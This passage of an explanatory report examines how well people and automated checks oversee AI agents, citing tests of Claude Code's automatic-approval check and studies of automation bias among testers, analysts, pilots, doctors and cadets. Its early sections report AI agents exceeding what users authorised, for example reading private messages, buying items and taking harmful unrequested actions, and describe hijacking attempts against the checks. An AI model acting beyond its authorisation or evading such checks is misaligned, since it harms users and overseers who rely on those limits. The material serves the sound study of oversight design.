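The 89% figure comes from actions chosen to be clearly dangerous. Real cases are often less clear, because the danger depends on what the user meant to allow. Anthropic earlier tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

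Outsiders have tested the check too, mostly at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried synthetic attacks on it in a two-week pilot, and Anthropic reports that the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with automatic approval switched on, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no check, so most of the resistance came from the models. A more independent benchmark, AmPermBench, found that in deliberately ambiguous cases, automated permission systems missed some actions that needed a person's approval.

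The software developer Simon Willison readily believed that people approve requests by reflex. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the check let through 11% of dangerous actions, and he asked for more independent confirmation that it resists attack. His position is reasonable because the evidence that the testers reviewed badly is stronger than the evidence that the check is good enough to replace careful review. Anthropic also still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

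### What a 13.6% catch rate is worth

The earlier expected-utility calculation shows how little such review achieves. A right action gains 1, a wrong one loses 9, and each review subtracts 0.1. Here *p* is the probability that the action is right, and the table leaves out mistaken rejections.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 0.894 and 0.935 |
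| All testers | 13.6% | 0.897 and 0.918 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | no value of *p* |
| Automatic check | 89% | 0.548 and 0.988 |

With a catch rate of 13.6%, asking the reviewer is best only in a very narrow range, and even there the benefit is tiny. At *p* = 0.90, asking is worth about 0.02, compared with 0.80 for a reviewer who catches everything.

### Would analysts do better?

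Analysts might catch more than the testers did, because an analyst who approves three assessments a day has time to read them and will have to defend them under their own name. This makes an assessment more like the plans that Claude Code users often rejected than like a routine request. But everything the testers needed to recognise the danger was on the screen, which isn't the case for analysts. An analyst can read "the factory imports whole engines" ten times without discovering that it rests on a mistranslation.

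A smaller experiment shows how much the setting matters. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those 7 actions while allowing 94.1% of the actions the task required.

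Participants in Yan's experiment caught 60% of the out-of-bounds actions, more than four times the testers' catch rate. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, and the session took only about 11 minutes. The actions also had familiar consequences. Some of the 40% that participants allowed may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were glad of the help. Without that action, the catch rate would have been about 68%.

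The two studies therefore suggest that review can work reasonably well when problems are frequent, easy to understand and few enough to consider one by one. Analysts at an intelligence agency would face the opposite conditions if they had to approve every step taken by an agent that is right 95% of the time.

People who carefully review what an agent produces may still pay little attention to how it did the work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. An analyst might likewise check a draft line by line after approving, without much thought, the search that revealed the factory's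 name to an outside database.

Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may hear about more problems. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent the profession.

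### Automatic approval with a person in reserve

If people review badly because they get too many requests, one remedy is to send them fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that refers more actions to a person can be less safe than one that refers only a few, because each request uses some of the reviewer's attention.

The testers' catch rates give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the day. A person who reviews all 500, catching 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 and 5% after that, will stop 0.6 dangerous actions on average. If software first picks out the 25 most suspicious actions, including 6 of the dangerous ones, and the person reviews only those 25 and catches 17% of the dangerous ones, they will stop 1.0 on average. About 9 of the 10 dangerous actions still get through,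 so the software also needs to block some of them by itself.

In rough outline, Claude Code's automatic mode lets low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead without a check. A second AI model checks other actions against the user's request and blocks those that look dangerous, after which the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. If the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from that model to keep them from leading it to a bad decision. By November 2026, this was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

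Among real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of automatically approved ones. Users chose the mode themselves, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

Human review may still be the weak point when people see only the actions an AI model refers to them. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved 8 routine actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those 7, no better than people who reviewed everything. Fewer requests might help more in a long working day than in an 11-minute session, where nobody had time to get tired.

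Letting people set rules in advance worked less well. Participants in a third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the system referred to them. Overall, their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already made the important decision, but the experiment didn't test this.

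People who get tired of approval requests can also switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request had not made clear what the action would do.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

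Anthropic's data also show that supervision changes with practice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes its analysis of millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

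Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users focus their attention more effectively, and a rule that made them approve every step would waste it.

These users may instead have become less vigilant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. An increase in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because people interrupt for many reasons. In 17% of the interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. A user who quickly stops an agent that is wasting their time can still overlook one that is about to delete the wrong records.

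The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to doubts that human review holds up. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review when their approval was required, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. They intervened most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). The difference may partly reflect how rare risky commands are.

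Both readings could be true for different kinds of error. Interrupting works well when a mistake is visible and reversible, as when an agent starts rewriting the wrong file. It does little good after the agent has sent a confidential document to an outside service. Users who complete 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changed them.

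### Security analysts and the alerts they never see

Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks, must sort large numbers of alerts, most of them harmless. AI could help by closing the harmless ones, but its mistakes would then be very hard to find.

Suppose an AI system sorts 10,000 alerts, 20 of which are real attacks. It refers 100 alerts to an analyst, including 18 of the attacks, and closes the other 9,900, including the remaining 2. Nearly one in five referred alerts is real, which should be enough to keep the analyst interested. Only one in 4,950 closed alerts is real, so even a dutiful reviewer would soon conclude that checking them was pointless. A random check of 5% of the closed alerts would probably miss both attacks.

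Research on how security analysts work with AI is still limited. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to interpret technical data such as commands, or to help with their writing, and made the important judgements themselves. This suggests that experts don't automatically hand over decisions when a capable tool becomes part of their routine. But these analysts chose when to consult the model, so the study offers little evidence about what happens when a system sorts every alert before an analyst sees it. It also did not measure how many of the model's wrong answers the analysts caught.

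### Do reviewers lose the skill to review?

Routine use might also make people worse at the work itself, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths.

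The study looked only at procedures done without the AI. Before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so the fall isn't explained by beginners failing to learn.

The study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed at the same time. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because doctors may find more with the AI than they ever did without it. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable or wrong. A drop of about a fifth within months would be serious for an agency that relies on its analysts to notice when an agent has failed.

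Analysts might lose their skills more slowly than doctors do, or less visibly. Spotting an adenoma depends on fast visual attention, and a doctor who gets used to highlights on the screen may search less actively. Judging whether a factory makes drone engines depends more on knowledge, which may last longer without practice. If analysts did some assessments without the agent every month to stay in practice, the agency could also use the results to track any loss of skill.

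### Testing reviewers during live work

Planted errors could also show whether analysts' review holds up over time, if an agency keeps adding them to normal work and tracks the catch rate for months. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The screener learns straight away whether the weapon was part of a test.

The test needs about 170 planted errors in the first month and another 170 in the sixth to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 35%. With 20 analysts, that is eight or nine errors each in each of those months, or roughly 2% of the items for someone who reviews 400 a month.

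Placing the errors at random points in the day would separate tiredness within a shift from a decline over months. The agency could also give randomly chosen analysts half as many cases to see whether volume is the cause. If their catch rate still fell over the months, lost vigilance or lost skill would be a more likely explanation than overload. The monthly assessments done without the agent would help to distinguish lost vigilance from lost skill.

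Such a test could also settle the argument over whether experienced users focus their supervision better or have merely stopped paying attention. Users who focus better should catch more of the serious planted errors than newcomers do, even though they approve more of everything else, while users who have stopped paying attention should miss serious and trivial errors alike.

The catch rate measured with planted errors would probably be somewhat too high, because planting makes errors more common and analysts who know about the tests will look harder for them. An agency that measures a catch rate of 30% should assume that its analysts catch less than that when nobody is testing them.

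## Can a different form of interaction reduce over-reliance?

Most of the systems described so far give analysts a conclusion and leave them to find its faults. Some researchers think the problem is giving a conclusion at all. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares such systems to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to decide, however unsure he is, and then defends his advice. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller described the two at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though that doesn't show that Prudence's approach leads to better decisions.

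Miller blames fixation. An analyst who first sees "drone engines" looks for evidence about drone engines and may hardly consider anything else. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, call this reasoning backward, from the answer to the data. In their studies, people often relied on recommendations sensibly for easy decisions but over-relied much more for hard ones, where they had little basis for disagreeing. Over-reliance also grew with repeated use, even when sessions were short and spread out, so tiredness doesn't fully explain it.

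If fixation causes over-reliance, changing when or whether people see a recommendation should help more than adding an explanation to it.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with AI advice:

- **On demand:** the suggestion appears only if the person clicks for it.
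- **Update:** the person decides first, then sees the suggestion and may change the answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appears after 30 seconds.

The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

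| When the AI was wrong about what to remove | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Cognitive forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. On the full decision, including the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

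Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed (57% with cognitive forcing, 56% without), because people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. Accuracy changed much more when the AI was wrong, so people were not just rejecting all suggestions more often.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, the people who trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong.

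People who enjoy mental effort gained more from cognitive forcing. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy on the full decision rose from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. On the easier question of what to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts.

### Answering what the analyst probably thinks

A contrastive explanation gives reasons for preferring the AI's answer to another one the analyst probably has in mind, while an ordinary explanation gives reasons only for the AI's answer. For the 60 crates, a contrastive explanation might read: "Many officers would accept 'tractor parts' because the paperwork is in order, but identical weights fit engines better." The analyst reads the comparison before deciding.

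*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this in which 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. For a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates and explained why it suited her better than resistance training, which it predicted most people would choose. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with the AI, then five more alone. The AI was right in ten of the 14.

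Participants followed 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions with either kind of explanation. But in the last five tasks, people who had seen contrastive explanations were right 47% of the time, compared with 39% of those who had seen ordinary ones and 32% of those who had never had the AI. Contrastive explanations might therefore help to prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared if the benefit lasts, which is unknown because the test came straight after the training.

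The design of the experiment may explain why over-reliance didn't fall. When the AI was wrong, the alternative it argued against was usually even worse, so the explanation made a poor answer look good by comparison. An agent that wrongly suspects drone engines could mislead an analyst in the same way by comparing them with an implausible alternative instead of tractor parts.

Another group answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than theirs. They followed 59% of the wrong suggestions, so deciding first did not protect them in this case. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument against a person's answer was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of thinking first. This group also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw the contrast before deciding.

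### Evidence for each hypothesis and no recommendation

Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the analyst picks a hypothesis and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The analyst repeats this with other hypotheses until one seems best. The system may narrow down the options, but it doesn't recommend one.

Evaluative AI resembles a method intelligence analysts already have, the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst tries to eliminate hypotheses and keeps the one with the least evidence against it. With evaluative AI, the software supplies and weighs much of the evidence, which saves time but gives the analyst less reason to search for what is missing.

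One way to weigh the evidence is to calculate

weight of evidence = log(probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false).

Suppose identical crate weights occur in 60% of drone-engine shipments, 20% of tractor-part shipments and 40% of generator shipments, and that all three are equally likely beforehand. If the crates don't contain drone engines, the chance of identical weights is the average of 20% and 40%, or 30%. The ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is +0.69, so this evidence favours engines. With invented figures for a second item, the analyst might see:

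| Evidence | Drone engines | Tractor parts | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crate weighs 25 kg | +0.69 | −0.92 | 0 |
| A farm supplier placed the order | −1.39 | +1.39 | −0.56 |

The system's recommendation is hidden, but an analyst can still find it by adding up the columns. The method is also less useful with only two hypotheses, because evidence for one counts equally against the other.

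#### Three tests with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 lay people to judge whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
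| Average time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The middle column shows that hiding the recommendation isn't enough. People who saw evidence without knowing which price it supported often ignored it and judged the house for themselves, so they missed much of the model's good advice as well.

Evidence for all three prices did better, lowering over-reliance by 20.6 percentage points compared with the recommendation, but it also raised under-reliance by 6.6 points. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, switching to it is worthwhile only when the model is right less than about 76% of the time. If following wrong advice does nine times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, as in the earlier release calculation, that threshold rises to about 97%.

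Misleading evidence still misled people. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured "medium", and everyone chose it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of citations in dermatology, points to a related risk that doctors may treat the presence of a source as a substitute for checking the answer.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. In the study, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Those in the evaluative group had to click to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were the least accurate of the five groups, and people who saw only a recommendation were the most accurate, but the differences could be due to chance. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened all the evidence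 for every stranger, although accurate estimates could earn them up to £6. The question also had just two possible answers, so the method had little chance to help.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared the two approaches with 290 people and found equal performance but a different pattern of errors. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they need to say yes. Suppose two customs officers each make 20 mistakes in 100 shipments. One misses 15 shipments of engines and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones, while the other misses 5 and wrongly flags 15. They are equally accurate, but the second needs less evidence to flag a shipment. Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence participants required, among experts as much as novices. An agency that measured only accuracy would not notice this, even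 if one kind of error did far more harm than the other.

Miller helped run both studies that favour evaluative AI, and the one independent test found no improvement. The idea is promising for questions with several plausible answers, but an agency shouldn't assume it will make analysts more accurate.

#### Feedback on the analyst's own plan

A language model can behave more like Prudence, because it can respond to a person's written reasoning. Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment in which people chose investment funds to suit a given investor. One tool recommended funds. The other prompted people to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on what they might have overlooked. With the second tool, people built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, and they worried less about whether to trust the AI. But participants were evenly split on which tool they preferred,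 partly because the recommendations gave them more new ideas.

An analyst could use the second tool by writing "probably tractor parts, because the buyer sells farm machinery" and asking what would count against that. The agent might then point out that the buyer opened three months ago. But if the analyst has never thought of generators, the agent may not mention them when it comments on the tractor theory.

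### Support before the emergency

An analyst may also rely less on a recommendation if they already know the situation when it arrives. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to decide where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. Each of four groups had eight pilots and a different system:

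- **Table only:** once a problem arose, pilots could open a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather and distance.
- **Recommendations:** the table also marked up to three recommended airports.
- **Continuous support:** pilots could see the table throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red, but it never recommended an airport.
- **Both:** pilots had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations once a problem arose.

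In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system favoured nearby Hanover. Many other planes would also divert there, and Hanover had filled up in the real incident that inspired the scenario. The system didn't take traffic into account, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table.

| System | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
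| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

This is good evidence that recommendations can stop professionals from considering something they otherwise would. It also resembles the hardest error for an intelligence analyst to catch, in which the agent never finds an important document.

The evidence that continuous support is safer is weak. Only the recommendations group differed clearly from the pilots who had just the table, and the gap between six pilots and four could easily be due to chance. A study would need about 58 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 75% and 50%.

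The highlights could mislead pilots too. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots knew that the runways were safe, but many found the red hard to ignore, while pilots who saw the plain table barely mentioned the water. A system can therefore influence a decision even when it only highlights facts.

Continuous support did not slow the pilots down. After an engine failure, all three AI groups decided an average of 85 to 119 seconds faster than the group with only the table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for that difference is weaker. Many of them had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan, while the others had to check it first. In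 the Hamburg scenario, where nobody was in a hurry, the systems made no clear difference to decision times.

All 32 pilots accepted the highlights, but 11 rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful, while 17 found them helpful or wanted them. Thirty said the system's main benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information.

An intelligence agency could copy this by having an agent maintain a table of a factory's suppliers, shipments and customers, including contradictory reports. The analyst would check it regularly, so they would have a provisional view before the ministry asked. This works only for factories the agency already knows might matter. The pilots' preparation also helped less when the problem was not the kind they had prepared for.

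### Several likely answers, or advice only when it helps

A system can also show its uncertainty by listing several likely answers. Conformal prediction sets the number of answers so that the list contains the right one in at least a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

Suppose a customs agency knows the contents of 19 past shipments. For each one, it looks up the probability that its classifier gave to the true contents, then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. It uses the 18th as the cut-off, because 18 is 90% of 20 (the 19 past shipments plus the new one). If the 18th probability is 0.15, the system lists every answer for the new shipment that has a probability of at least 0.15.

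| New shipment | Drone engines | Tractor parts | Generators | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Drone engines or tractor parts |
| B | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 | Tractor parts |

For shipment A, the officer sees that the system hasn't ruled out tractor parts, so the officer has to decide between the two answers. For shipment B, the officer sees a single answer, which works like an ordinary recommendation and could cause the same over-reliance.

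The 90% figure holds only if new shipments resemble the old ones, so it could fail when smugglers change their methods. It is also an average, so the list could include the right answer far less often for unusual cargo. An officer who considers only the listed answers will always be wrong when the right one is missing.

Cresswell and colleagues found in 2024 that people classified images more accurately when conformal prediction gave them a list of likely answers, according to Kornowicz. Such a list would probably help officers most when they know something that distinguishes the options on it, such as what the buyer normally sells.

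Selective advice gives a recommendation only when it is likely to help and otherwise leaves the decision to the person. Kornowicz describes a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people always saw an explanation but saw the recommendation only when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. They thought more independently and over-relied on the AI less.

Much of the benefit can come from removing bad advice, even if people check the rest no more carefully. Suppose an AI is wrong in 25 of 100 cases and people follow 60% of its wrong advice, which leads to 15 mistakes. If the system withholds its advice in 30 doubtful cases, including 18 where it is wrong, only 7 wrong recommendations remain. If people still follow 60% of those, they will make about 4 mistakes from following wrong advice.

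As with learning to defer, the method helps only if people are better than the AI at the 30 doubtful cases. People may also misinterpret a missing recommendation. In Skitka's flight experiment, students missed many events that the automated aid failed to announce, and a customs officer might similarly assume that a shipment without a recommendation is harmless. The screen should therefore show that the system is unsure.

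### Time, effort and the off switch

These methods take very different amounts of time. If each suggestion took 30 seconds to appear, an analyst with 300 alerts to clear in four hours would spend two and a half hours waiting. In Kornowicz's study, the evaluative group took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only a recommendation. An extra 11 seconds on each of the 300 alerts would add almost an hour. The house-price study found no extra time, and the pilots were at least as fast with continuous support as with recommendations, although they had already spent time looking at the table.

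A common objection is that busy analysts will switch off anything that makes them work harder. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. This supports the objection only indirectly, because analysts who must defend an assessment may accept effort that volunteers avoid. But the developers who turned off approval requests for their coding agents give us reason to worry that analysts would do something similar.

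An agency could lock the setting, but it can't make analysts think through the evidence. An analyst who has to enter a first answer can type "tractor parts" every time and wait for the agent's recommendation. If the system gives no recommendation, the analyst could paste the evidence into another AI tool and ask for one.

The objection is much weaker if the agency uses demanding methods only where they are worth the effort. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, when the person responsible has time to explore the options. That would include an assessment of a drone factory but not 300 routine alerts.

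### What a decisive comparison would measure

None of these experiments compares all the main alternatives on the same task, so their figures can't show which is best. A better trial would randomly assign working analysts to receive a recommendation, a recommendation after their own first answer, evidence for each hypothesis, a prediction set, continuous support, or no help from the agent. The groups using the agent would have the same model and documents, so that only the form of interaction differed between them.

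The unaided group is necessary because analysts can reach the agent's wrong conclusion by themselves. Le and colleagues counted any choice of the model's wrong price as over-reliance, even when people had never seen its recommendation. If 30% of unaided analysts make a certain mistake and 50% make it after seeing the agent's evidence, the agent accounts for only 20 of those 50 percentage points.

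Some of the planted errors should be visible in the documents, and others should depend on something the agent left out, as with the traffic at Hanover. Cognitive forcing might help analysts catch visible errors but not omissions, and a single over-reliance figure would hide that difference. The researchers would also need to measure under-reliance.

The trial should last several months, because over-reliance can grow with use. Time per case should include any time analysts spend reading a continuous display beforehand. Halfway through, the agency could make the new forms of interaction optional and record who switches them off, especially on busy days. At the end, all the analysts could assess some new cases without the agent, to test whether any of the methods had preserved or improved their skill.

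## Do expertise and training protect analysts?

Most people in the experiments so far had no training in the task or in AI, so an agency might expect its own analysts to do better. The EU's AI Act relies partly on the same expectation when it requires organisations to choose competent, trained overseers. But an analyst can know a lot about drone factories and very little about how language models fail, or the reverse, so an agency needs to know which kind of knowledge helps.

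### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people with more background in AI are better at deciding when to follow an AI. In 2022 they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy's. The answer depended on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

After five practice rounds with feedback, participants saw ten aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, and they described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

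People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. People with a little more followed it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. If the pattern holds for analysts, a one-hour introduction to an agent could do harm, because they might learn what the agent can do before they learn how it fails.

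The survey compared people who already had different backgrounds, though, so it didn't test the effect of training. Its measure of AI background also combined knowledge with familiarity and everyday use. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the top of the scale reflects exposure to AI much more than understanding of it.

### West Point cadets and young civilians

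In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, took the same test for *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measured over-reliance only from responses to AI advice on the easier images, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

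Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often both groups switched when it was wrong. In a statistical model restricted to wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%).

Even the higher figures leave out people who had made the AI's mistake before they saw its advice. With only two possible answers, a person can switch to the wrong one only after starting with the right one. Cadets got 77% of the practice images right and civilians 52%. If they did about as well in the real rounds, the results look roughly like this:

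| When the AI's advice was wrong | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the wrong answer, share of all trials | 18% | 8% |
| Switched, share of trials they began with the right answer | 35% | 11% |
| Ended with the wrong answer | 66% | 31% |

The measure in the bottom row is closest to how most other experiments measure over-reliance, and the civilians' 66% is similar to the rates among car buyers and people choosing ingredients. If the civilians improved after practice, the gaps in the lower two rows would be smaller.

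A practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets may therefore have resisted the AI because they were better at recognising aircraft, or were trying harder. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice images are a crude measure of skill. In the same model, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that West Point's AI teaching explains the gap, although the model tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve like the one in the 2022 survey.

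The cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. Across all the trials, they changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in training. For civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and analysts should care about a system's testing. In this experiment, however, both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong, so the description was no guide to accuracy. Cadets might respond just as readily to a vendor's exaggerated test results as to accurate ones.

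The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That addresses people's skill at the task better than it addresses their attitudes to AI. A more serious problem is that the training wasn't randomly assigned. West Point selects its students, they expect to use such systems in combat, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The study is good evidence that these future officers resisted wrong advice on a simple task, but weak evidence that training was the reason. It also couldn't test errors of omission, because nobody had to notice something the adviser had left out.

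#### Did cadets reject good advice as often as civilians?

Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice, but the trial counts suggest a simpler explanation.

The study's count of 229 rejections of correct advice probably includes every trial in which a cadet kept their first answer, even if the AI agreed with it. The cadets had 516 trials with AI advice on easier images, and the advice should have been correct in about half of them, or 258. A count of 229 would mean that they rejected correct advice 89% of the time. But cadets who were right on 77% of the images would already have had the correct answer in about 199 of the 258 trials, with nothing to reject.

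Without those 199 trials, about 30 real rejections remain, or 12% of the correct advice. The same calculation for civilians gives 38%, or about 25% if their accuracy rose to 65% after practice. These rough estimates suggest that cadets may have been better than civilians at accepting good advice as well as resisting bad advice. The published figures can't show that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

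Experts in other fields seem to reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. Some of this aversion is reasonable, since experts more often have grounds to disagree. But the same article describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

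### Doctors with AI training and radiologists with experience

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. According to Decentrialz's entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, participants needed at least ten hours of training in using language models, including practice in evaluating their output. Many agencies would give their analysts less training than that.

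The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's recommendations. The recommendations were all correct for a randomly chosen half of the doctors and contained planted errors in three cases for the rest. Doctors with correct recommendations scored about 85% and those with some faulty ones about 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the faulty recommendations affected only the three cases they appeared in, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

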